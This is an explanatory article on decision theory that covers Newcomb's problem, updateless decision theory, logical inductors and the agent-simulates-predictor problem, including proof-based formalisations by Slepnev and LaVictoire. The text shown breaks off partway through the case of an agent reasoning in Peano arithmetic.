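# Agent-simulates-predictor problems and the ordering of decisions in logical time

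## What are Newcomb's problem and updateless decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on facts the agent may not know. One of its puzzles, the agent-simulates-predictor problem, is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what a predictor expected it to do. Most discussion of the puzzle assumes some familiarity with updateless decision theory, probabilities for mathematical facts, and a little logic about what one formal system can prove about another. Some of it also uses logical time, an informal ordering of decisions based on which ones take account of which others.

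### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. An agent faces two boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent cannot see which. The agent may take only the large box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a good record put the million in the large box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to two-box. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

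| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that two respectable principles support opposite choices here. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, so it dominates one-boxing. But one-boxers usually find the million and two-boxers usually do not, so a calculation that treats the choice as evidence about the prediction favours one-boxing.

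Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes, in line with the dominance argument. It evaluates an action only by what the action can cause, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If that box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken, which means using probabilities conditional on the action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. Two-boxing brings $1,001,000 one time in a hundred and $1,000 otherwise, for an expected value of $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

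Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure, or an accurate model of it, appears. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses such a model. If the agent supposes that its procedure returns "two-box", it must also suppose that the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty, so it one-boxes.

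FDT and EDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons. They disagree about another standard case, the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. EDT in its simple form advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both permit it. The lesion does not contain a model of the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent has no reason to think its health would be different if it decided differently.

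Philosophers still disagree about which answer to Newcomb's problem is rational. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal theorists commonly reply that the problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some can also concede that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though the act itself will be irrational. Updateless decision theory starts from this gap between the best disposition to have and the best act to perform.

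### Agents as programs

FDT relies on the idea that a prediction can depend on a later choice. This is easier to understand when the agent is a program. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) introduced updateless decision theory and asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S. The algorithm knows S. It receives a string X containing all its memories and observations, and must return a string Y, its decision. The question is what difference it makes whether S returns Y or some other string Z on input X.

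S's output Y most directly affects any program that runs S as a subroutine, since that program receives Y and continues from there. Dai calls such effects computational consequences. He calls a wider class of effects logical consequences. Suppose a second program S′ has different code but always returns the same output as S. A program that runs S′ never runs S, but its behaviour still varies with what S returns. The same holds, more weakly, if S′ matches S only on some inputs. A predictor that analyses an agent's source code is roughly this kind of program, and Dai treats a physical universe with an agent in it as a very large program that contains S.

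Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the relation with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be nearly sure that the other does too, because the same sum determines both displays, even though neither calculator affects the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision procedure corresponds to the sum, and the agent's choice and the prediction correspond to the two displays. An imperfect predictor is like a calculator that sometimes malfunctions, which weakens the connection without removing it.

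This relation is *logical dependence*, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence". Two facts are logically dependent when the output of the same computation determines both, whether or not they are causally linked. Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a different color in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

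Arbital's index page *Logical decision theories* gives the rule common to these theories as "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." A deterministic program can return only one output on a given input, and any other output is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7337. But to compare its options, the agent has to consider what would follow if the program returned each of them, and all but one of those suppositions contradict logic. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical difficulty and observe that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. They also grant that the lack of a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions is the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

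### Updateless decision theory

A variant of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, shows why someone might want to choose policies before acts. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it expects that the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing both full. An agent that follows CDT or EDT takes both boxes if it sees them full, because it can see that the million is there. An accurate predictor foresees this, so such agents nearly always find the large box empty and leave with $1,000, while agents that would have left the small box behind find $1,000,000.

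An agent does well here by having a good *policy*, a rule that specifies what to do for each thing the agent might observe or compute. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories in which the agent follows the policy that looks best from a standpoint before its observations. A policy can prescribe different actions for different observations, so the agent still uses what it observes to choose its action, but not to revise its estimate of which policy is best.

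Dai's original version, now known as UDT 1.0, evaluates single actions from this earlier standpoint. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an exact definition. The agent cares about a list of programs, each of which might describe its world, and E stands for one complete way in which all of them might run. U(E) is the utility of that outcome. The last ingredient is a function M, the "mathematical intuition", which returns the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would run in the way E describes if the agent returned output Y on input X. Having received X, the agent computes for each possible Y

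EU(Y) = the sum, over all E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the Y with the highest value. X appears in the formula only as part of the supposition "my code returns Y on X". Nowhere does the agent discard the possible worlds that conflict with having observed X.

Counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's own examples, illustrates the effect. An agent holds $100, and a fair coin is flipped. If it lands heads, the agent is asked to hand over the $100. If it lands tails, a predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided that it expects the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this sees nothing to gain by paying and keeps its money. A UDT 1.0 agent pays, because it still gives tails a weight of one half. With an accurate predictor, returning "pay" on the input "heads" leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing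 leaves it with $100 in both cases.

Dai found and repaired a flaw in UDT 1.0. His *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* (2011) restates his example of the flaw. Omega, the usual name for the powerful being in such stories, tells the agent that it has just been copied and that each copy has a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose option A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

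Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 asks what follows if the code returns A on input 1, which depends on what the same code returns on input 2. If its mathematical intuition treats the two inputs alike, A and B look equally good, so the copy breaks the tie with some rule, such as alphabetical order, and picks A. Copy 2 reaches the same tie and also picks A, so both get nothing. A UDT 1.0 agent whose mathematical intuition already predicts A from copy 1 and B from copy 2 would collect the money, but the definition doesn't ensure that an agent has such an intuition.

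UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once. In McAllister's notation the agent considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs, computes

EU(f) = the sum, over all E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

and only then looks at its input X and returns whatever the best f prescribes for X. In the example there are four mappings. Two of them give both copies the same option and pay nothing. The other two, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2", pay $10 to each copy. These also tie, but now the tie is harmless, since both copies carry out the same calculation before they consult their numbers, break the tie in the same way and so arrive at the same mapping.

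The flaw can arise without separate copies. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, describes a case in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its choice differs from what a simulation of it picks on seeing the coin land the other way. If the agent's prior makes it likely that the simulation picks $10, UDT 1.0 also picks $10, whichever way the coin lands. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and picks $20.

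UDT combines two ideas. It chooses policies instead of acts, and it evaluates each policy by its logical consequences as well as its causal ones. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) examine these ideas separately in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They judge the second promising but find no fully satisfactory way to formalise it.

### Logical uncertainty and logical inductors

The function M is a placeholder for the agent's way of forming beliefs about what follows from its own output. Dai assumed that the agent has some way to do this, and listed how it could do so as an open problem. The problem is one of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with ordinary uncertainty using the example of Alexei, an idealised video-game player who can hold the entire game in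 his mind. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given deterministic game will respond to a given sequence of button presses. A real reasoner may know the complete rules of chess and still have no idea whether White can force a win.

Standard probability theory, which describes reasoners like Alexei, assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe to derive. An agent that must estimate the consequences of its own code needs something weaker. If it already knew for certain what it was going to do, every alternative would have probability zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. The agent can therefore compare its options in this way only while it is uncertain of its own output. Computation reduces that uncertainty much as observation reduces uncertainty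 about the world, and the definitions of UDT 1.0 and 1.1 leave open how much computation the agent should do before it consults M.

The best-developed theory of logical uncertainty uses *logical inductors*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day as it computes. The definition treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement proves true. The algorithm qualifies if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. This implies that the probabilities converge, that their limits are coherent, and that the inductor learns patterns well before it can check the individual cases. For instance, if no efficient method predicts certain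 remote digits of π better than chance, the inductor eventually gives each possible value of such a digit a probability of about one in ten. These guarantees concern only the long run. The algorithm would still satisfy the definition if its first thousand days of prices were replaced with arbitrary numbers, so its early probabilities may be very bad, and the definition sets no day by which they must become good.

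### Proof, consistency and soundness

Several versions of the agent-simulates-predictor problem use no probabilities, and the agent or the predictor searches for proofs instead. A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can check such a list line by line without understanding what the statements mean. It can also search for proofs by trying every list up to a given length, though this may take an enormous amount of time.

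A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may still prove false statements.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the natural numbers. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. Because one can code programs and proofs as numbers, PA can also express and prove facts about what programs do. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is far stronger and is the usual foundation for mathematics.

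ZFC proves that PA is sound. Within ZFC one can construct the set of natural numbers, show that every axiom of PA holds of it, and show that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. Every theorem of PA is therefore true of the natural numbers, and PA is consistent. PA cannot reach even the weaker conclusion about itself. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove its own consistency. (The theorem applies equally to ZFC, so confidence in ZFC has to come from somewhere other than a proof in ZFC.)

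If PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a system that is consistent but unsound. It is unsound because the new axiom is false. It is consistent because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Because ZFC is stronger than PA, an agent that reasons in ZFC can use a general rule that an agent confined to PA lacks. If a predictor has found a proof in PA that the agent will one-box, the ZFC agent can infer "I one-box" from "PA proves that I one-box", and it can do the same for any other statement of arithmetic. If PA had this rule, it could infer 0 = 1 from "PA proves 0 = 1". Since PA proves that 0 is not 1, it could then prove its own consistency.

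## Why does an agent that can compute the prediction get less money?

In April 2010 Gary Drescher, whom Yudkowsky and Soares credit with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, described another variant on a private mailing list about decision theory. It is usually called the agent-simulates-predictor problem (ASP). The possible contents of the boxes and the predictor's rule for filling the large one are the same as in Newcomb's problem.

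In this version of the problem, the predictor works out its prediction from a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can compute, without simulating the agent in detail. The agent follows UDT and can compute far more than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's entire program and read the prediction before it chooses.

This agent leaves with $1,000. A slower agent with the same decision theory can leave with $1,000,000.

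### The argument step by step

Drescher's argument has four steps.

1. The agent can deduce the prediction. It has time to run the predictor's program to the end, so before it chooses it can prove either that the predictor expected one-boxing or that the predictor expected two-boxing.
2. A fact that the agent has deduced has probability 1, and it keeps probability 1 whatever action the agent supposes it will take. The agent therefore does not regard the prediction as depending on its choice.
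3. With the prediction held fixed, two-boxing brings $1,000 more than one-boxing, whichever prediction the agent has found. The agent two-boxes.
4. The predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 without simulating anything. It knows that the agent uses UDT and will compute the prediction, and it can see that such an agent two-boxes in either case. It leaves the large box empty.

The formula for UDT 1.0 gives the same figures. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the probability that the function M assigns to a full large box depends on the agent's output Y. With an accurate predictor, the agent therefore compares about $1,000,000 for one-boxing with about $1,000 for two-boxing. Once the agent has computed the prediction, M returns the same probability of a full box for both values of Y. The agent then compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,001,000 for two-boxing if the predictor expected one-boxing,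 or $0 with $1,000 if it expected two-boxing.

The predictor and the agent are both right about the facts. The predictor expects two-boxing, the agent's simulation correctly shows this, and the agent two-boxes. A prediction of one-boxing would have been false, because this kind of agent would have discovered it and taken both boxes. An accurate predictor must therefore predict two-boxing, which costs the agent the million.

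| Agent | Prediction | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent too slow to compute the prediction | One-boxing | One box | $1,000,000 |
| UDT agent that computes the prediction | Two-boxing | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Program that always one-boxes | One-boxing | One box | $1,000,000 |

The slower UDT agent does well because it cannot work out what the predictor did, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on its own output. The program that always one-boxes does equally well without any decision theory. Drescher concluded that the agent would do better with a theory that takes only the large box here and whose choice the predictor can work out in advance. The agent needs both properties, because if it one-boxed for reasons the predictor could not foresee, it would find the box empty.

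Writing a program that wins this one game is easy. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) lists ASP as an open problem. In the comments, cousin_it (the pen name of Vladimir Slepnev, who worked on formal versions of UDT) explained that the difficulty is finding a general theory that handles this case without a special rule. He wrote that the versions of UDT at the time had no concept of when to stop thinking.

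### Why being updateless does not help

A UDT agent takes only one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, even though it can see the million. A reader asked cousin_it why an agent that can compute the prediction, and so can in effect see through the box, wouldn't also take one box for the same reason that it pays in counterfactual mugging.

UDT handles what the agent sees differently from what it deduces. What the agent sees is part of its input X, and UDT never discards the possible worlds that conflict with X. A deduction instead happens inside M, while M is computing what would follow from each possible output, and it changes the probabilities that M returns. In 2023, replying to an old objection in the same discussion, Wei Dai wrote that UDT 1.1 is not updateless with regard to logical facts. Choosing whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does, therefore makes no difference by itself.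 Once M has computed the prediction, it assigns the same probability to a full box under every policy, so the policies that take both boxes have an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

The same reader suggested that the agent could refuse to compute the prediction, since it can foresee that computing it leads to an empty box. The definitions of UDT do not allow this, because they treat M as given and let the agent choose among outputs or policies, but not change M's methods or running time. cousin_it added that an agent that searches for proofs will not find a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing, because the agent does not know that it will use only a small part of its computing power on the search. He thought a different implementation might fix this.

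Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these discussions, objected to the problem itself. He argued that the predictor might as well be a rock, because its answer does not depend on the agent's decision. In his view, the agent loses only because whoever states the problem has argued that the rock must have "two-box" written on it. If the predictor really were a rock, taking both boxes would be right, since the agent's choice could not change what was written on it.

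Drescher answered that the prediction is independent of the decision only in UDT's sense of dependence. The dispute is about whether an agent should use that sense when it chooses, so UDT's own verdict cannot settle it. Nesov replied that the arguments behind UDT's notion of dependence might still be strong enough to settle this case too. Dai answered in 2023 that, unlike a rock, the predictor reaches its answer by reasoning about the agent. It reasons that the agent uses UDT 1.1, has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, and will then update on the result and two-box.

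Dai's answer seems right about the predictor, which would have made a different prediction about a program that always one-boxes. But it doesn't answer Drescher's question, because a prediction can depend on the kind of agent and still be a fixed, provable fact for the agent that is choosing. Nesov came to prefer a version in which the agent can simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and doesn't have to use the result in any particular way if it does.

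Later writers reject different parts of Drescher's argument. In policy selection, a reasoner that has run only briefly chooses a policy before the longer computation starts, so the agent need not know the prediction when it settles how to act. Another response orders decisions by what depends on what. It does not hold a deduced prediction fixed, because the prediction already took account of the decision. Some argue that an agent which knows the predictor is accurate learns its own choice when it learns the prediction, so it has no well-defined probabilities for the other choice. Writing the problem out as programs tests whether the predictor can complete its deduction, which depends on what each party's formal system can prove. Defenders of two-boxing can accept all four steps of the argument and still deny that the smaller payoff shows a mistake.

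### The Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal thinking time

Drescher wrote that Dai and several others had already discussed Prisoner's Dilemma cases with a similar problem, and that he had distilled ASP from those cases.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, the table looks like this, with A's payoff first:

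| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two identical UDT agents cooperate because each reasons that the same algorithm produces both moves, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

Dai began from a version in which the players are similar but not identical and move one after the other. If the second player sees the first player's move and updates on it in the ordinary way, the correlation between the two moves disappears, and with it the second player's reason to cooperate. A UDT agent does not update on what it sees, so for it the correlation survives. But if the second player can also compute the first player's move, doing so removes its uncertainty about that move, so it again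 loses the correlation and its reason to cooperate, even without updating on what it sees.

He later gave a shorter version of the case in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Two UDT agents play once, and both know that A must decide within 10^100 computation steps, while B has 3^^^3. Multiple carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 3^3, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below. B can therefore run A's whole computation and have almost all of its steps left.

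B tries to derive what would follow from cooperating and from defecting. During this search it is likely to run A to the end and so prove what A does. Defecting gets B 3 instead of 2 if A cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if A defects, so B defects whichever move it proves A makes.

A cannot run B, but it can still reason in general terms that B will discover A's move and then defect. A then gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it defects too. B's extra steps let it exploit any slower player that cooperates, so a slower player that understands B will not cooperate. Both end up with 1 instead of 2.

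Dai called this the "unintentional simulation" problem. B simulates A without deciding to, because B's method of finding logical consequences is thorough and UDT does not treat that method as a choice. Banning all simulation of opponents would be a poor fix, because a rock-paper-scissors player who can compute the other's move should do so and win every round. Dai's proposed remedy, UDT2, has the agent also choose how long to think.

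Drescher turned this game into ASP by replacing the slower player, A, with a predictor. A filled box corresponds to cooperation by A, and an empty box to defection. Taking the small box corresponds to defection by B and brings the same kind of fixed gain. A defects to avoid getting 0, but the predictor has no payoff of its own and empties the box only because the rules require it to when it expects two-boxing. ASP is therefore a problem about a single agent's choice, and a conflict of interest cannot explain the bad result.

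Dai soon used the same method to make two more problems, which he posted on 12 April 2010 and reprinted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In one, the predictor does simulate the agent exactly, but only for 10^100 steps, and it predicts one-boxing only if the simulated agent has announced one-boxing by then. The agent has 10^200 steps available when it makes its real choice. If it uses more than 10^100 of them, the simulation runs out of time and the predictor does not predict one-boxing. An agent that concludes after 10^150 steps that one-boxing is better will therefore find the box empty.

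The other problem instead rewards an agent for being hard to predict. Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it take one. Omega has spent 10^100 steps, using every shortcut it could find, predicting which box the agent will take, and has put $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has slightly more steps, 10^100 + 10^50, but no copy of the predictor's code. If Omega can work out the result of the agent's method of choosing within 10^100 steps, the agent takes the empty box. The agent therefore needs a computation that Omega cannot shorten to fit within that limit.

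Dai concluded from these cases that the predictability of an agent's computation can matter at least as much as the final choice it produces. He thought many other properties of the computation might also affect the agent's surroundings. This goes further than anything in ASP, and it bears on whether such problems are fair tests of a decision theory. Dai was unsure whether UDT fails in all of them for the same reason. UDT seems to compute for too long in both ASP and the problem with the time limit, but he said the resemblance might be superficial.

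### The numbers game

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game in which a player's greater predictive power earns their opponent more money. A human and a UDT agent each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The UDT agent can simulate the human completely, but the human cannot simulate the agent and has only heard that it is a very powerful predictor.

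The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever number the human writes and give the best reply to it. The best reply to any number m below 10 is 10 − m, the amount left, so the human gets m dollars and should make m large. Writing 10 is risky, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write the 0 that the human needs. Writing 9 leaves the agent $1 to gain, so the human writes 9. The agent simulates the human, finds the 9, and writes 1, because that gets it $1 and any other number gets it nothing.

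Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that being better at prediction can harm an agent in this way. In Dai's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do worse than they could, whereas here the players divide the full $10 and the weaker reasoner gets $9. cousin_it, who called the game "the stupid winner paradox", supposed that two superintelligent players could agree on $5 each. Compared with that split, the agent's ability to simulate the human costs it $4.

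The origin of the game is disputed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes the game and credits it to "Slepnev (2011)", a LessWrong post of 19 May 2011 titled "Example Decision Theory Problem: 'Agent simulates predictor'". That post presents Drescher's problem and a formal version of it. Dai later wrote that the citation looked wrong, since he could find no description of the numbers game there, and that as far as he knew he was the first to come up with the game as something UDT handles badly. Slepnev had already included the game in a list of open problems in November 2010, without naming an inventor, so it did not originate in the 2011 post. Dai's claim is plausible, but much of the early discussion took place on the private mailing list, which outsiders cannot check.

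A smaller version makes the game easier to analyse. Gram_Stone (2015), in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reduced the range to the integers from 0 to 3 and the permitted total to 3. The interesting choices are then 1 and 2, with A's payoff first:

| | B writes 1 | B writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| A writes 2 | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

B is the predictor. If A writes 1, B foresees it and writes 2, so A gets $1. If A writes 2, B foresees it and writes 1, so A gets $2. A therefore writes 2. B does not have to be a perfect predictor for this to work. Suppose B predicts A's number correctly with probability p and always gives the best reply to its prediction. Writing 1 always pays A $1. Writing 2 pays A $2 when B is right and nothing when B is wrong, an average of 2p dollars. So A does better by writing 2 whenever B is right more than half the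 time.

Readers of the post pointed out that this game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Defecting is the best reply to either move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken the best reply to a driver who will certainly go straight is to swerve. A driver who visibly cannot swerve therefore has an advantage, and one reader said that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent. The numbers game would end the same way if the human wrote 9, showed it to the agent and left the room.

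The human in the original game does none of this and remains free to write 5. The human's advantage comes entirely from correctly believing that the agent will compute the number and then give the best reply to it. If the human knew that the agent would write 5 whatever it computed, writing 9 would earn the human nothing and writing 5 would earn $5.

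## What happens when agent and predictor are written as programs?

Drescher's predictor is slower than the agent and never runs it, but is certain that the agent will two-box. If both are programs that search for proofs, one can check whether the predictor can prove this. Vladimir Slepnev found a way for each to predict the other. The agent has more computing time, so it can run the predictor. The predictor has stronger axioms, so it can prove in a few lines what the agent's much longer computation will return.

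### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev had already turned the ordinary Newcomb's problem into a program in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. In slightly simplified form, the program world() contains the agent as a subprogram, agent(), which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

```
world():
    large = 1,000,000 if agent() = 1, otherwise 0
    small = 1,000
    return large if agent() = 1, otherwise large + small
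```

The program's first line computes the prediction, and its last line computes the payoff for the agent's choice. Both lines run the same code, so the prediction is always right.

The agent has the source code of world() and searches all proofs up to some maximum length for statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". It then takes the action for which it has proved the largest payoff u. This is called a *proof-based agent*. Two of the proofs it needs are easy and require only the text of world(). One shows that returning 1 implies a payoff of $1,000,000, and the other shows that returning 2 implies a payoff of $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

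In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. The agent returns only one action, so every statement about what its other action would imply is true. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* illustrates the danger with a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. Suppose the agent finds a proof that action 2 pays 0, and acts on it before finding the proof that action 2 pays 10. It takes action 1, which makes the statement "the agent takes action 2" false, so that statement implies anything, including a payoff of 0. The misleading proof is therefore valid. Slepnev calls such proofs "spurious".

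In Newcomb's problem, an agent that searches for proofs long enough will get at least $1,000,000 if its formal system is sound. It finds the easy proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and it acts on the largest payoff it has proved, which soundness guarantees it will receive. A spurious proof that one-boxing pays nothing does no harm once the agent has found the genuine one.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein define a similar agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves will lead to the one it is considering. They warn that the agent can find the best action only if PA is strong enough to prove what that action leads to. PA may be too weak if other programs in the environment are searching for proofs about the agent, as the predictor in ASP does.

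### How a slower predictor can foresee a faster agent

In Slepnev's model of ASP, the agent searches through proofs up to length M, and the predictor searches only up to a much smaller length N. The predictor's formal system has an extra axiom stating that the agent's formal system is consistent, which the agent's own system cannot prove. Slepnev wrote in a comment on *A model of UDT without proof limits* that some statements then have short proofs in the predictor's system but only long ones in the agent's.

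Let X be the amount in the large box. The predictor can show, without first using the value of X, that the agent will two-box. The agent has time to run the predictor, so it will find a proof that one-boxing pays X and a proof that two-boxing pays X + 1,000. It could take one box only if it had also found a proof that one-boxing pays a larger amount.

In that case the agent's formal system would prove two different payoffs for one-boxing, which together imply that the agent does not one-box. The same system could also check the agent's computation line by line and prove that it does one-box. The predictor's extra axiom rules out this contradiction, so the agent two-boxes whatever X is. The predictor proves this and leaves the large box empty, so X is 0.

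This formalizes the last step of Drescher's argument, and it relies on the extra axiom. A predictor with the same axioms as the agent could not prove that the agent's system is consistent. It could prove the weaker statement that the system has no contradiction with a proof shorter than length n. But a reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* cited results showing that the length of such proofs grows polynomially in n. The agent's limit M is far larger than the predictor's limit N, so the proof the predictor needs is unlikely to fit within N.

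A predictor that finds no proof either way needs a default, and Drescher's description does not supply one. Slepnev accepted that the problem was underspecified here and suggested that the predictor leave the large box empty.

One reader proposed a simpler rule: the predictor looks only for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and fills the large box only if it finds one. The reader compared this to FairBot, a Prisoner's Dilemma program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Slepnev thought the agent would still two-box, because it could still run the predictor and prove what was in the box. To reach a cooperative result, the agent would have to change its own search as well.

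### LaVictoire's lemma

Patrick LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) compares two pairs of programs, each made up of an agent and a predictor. In each pair, one program does a long search for proofs in PA and the other does a shorter search for proofs in ZFC. The agent one-boxes when it uses ZFC and two-boxes when it uses PA.

Both results use the following lemma. Let A() be a program that returns either 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a proof of length about log N that A() finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of length about log N of the statement

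A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1.

One direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound: if PA proves A() = 1, then A() = 1.

For the other direction, suppose A() returns 1. It does so after finitely many steps, each of which can be checked in PA. Writing out these checks gives a proof in PA that A() = 1. ZFC can prove that such a proof must exist, and the argument doesn't need to list the steps.

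The ZFC proof can be short because it has to include N but not count up to it, and the number of digits in N grows with log N. If N is 10^100, for example, it has 101 digits, whereas a record of the computation could have 10^100 entries. ZFC can therefore prove very quickly that PA would give the right answer about A(), even if finding that answer would take far too long.

LaVictoire estimated that the record would take PA some fixed multiple of N steps. A commenter on the post pointed out that it would probably be longer. A program may fill about n cells of memory in n steps, so the obvious way of writing the record, listing the memory's contents after every step, takes on the order of n² symbols. The commenter still expected the length to be polynomial. The lemma does not depend on the exact length, because ZFC has to prove only that the record exists.

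### The agent reasons in ZFC and one-boxes

When the agent has the stronger axioms, the predictor, Omega, searches all proofs in PA until it finds one that the agent one-boxes or one that the agent two-boxes, then fills or empties the large box accordingly. The agent searches proofs in ZFC, but only up to length N. On its first pass, it looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000. On later passes, it looks for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It stops at the first such proof and takes that action. If it finds none, it two-boxes.

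If N is large enough, the result follows in five steps.

1. By the lemma, ZFC quickly proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes.
2. Omega fills the large box if it finds a PA proof of one-boxing. ZFC therefore proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000.
3. The agent cannot find a proof that either action pays $1,001,000. If it did, it would take that action at once. ZFC could then check the agent's computation, prove that the agent took the action, and derive two different payoffs for it. This would make ZFC inconsistent. The same argument shows that the agent cannot find a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000,000.
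4. In its second pass, the agent finds the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and it one-boxes.
5. The agent's computation is finite, so PA has a proof that it one-boxes. Omega finds this proof and fills the large box.

LaVictoire calls this case "Agent Trusts Predictor". The agent never learns the prediction by running Omega, because Omega's search runs longer than the agent's. Instead, the agent relies on a general proof that Omega will be right whichever action the agent takes. It is in much the same position as the slower UDT agent in Drescher's problem, except that it can prove the connection between its choice and the prediction.

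### The agent reasons in PA and two-boxes

Now the two programs swap formal systems and limits. Omega searches proofs in ZFC up to length N, and leaves the large box empty if it cannot prove what the agent will do. The agent makes the same passes as before, but through all proofs in PA. It can search long enough to reproduce everything Omega does.

Omega can prove that the agent two-boxes by considering its own two possible predictions.

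1. By the lemma, this time applied to Omega's program, ZFC proves that PA can work out Omega's prediction, whatever it is.
2. Suppose that Omega predicts one-boxing. PA then proves that the large box is full and that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. PA does not prove that one-boxing pays this much, because the agent might then one-box and receive only $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. The agent finds the proof about two-boxing in its first pass and takes both boxes.
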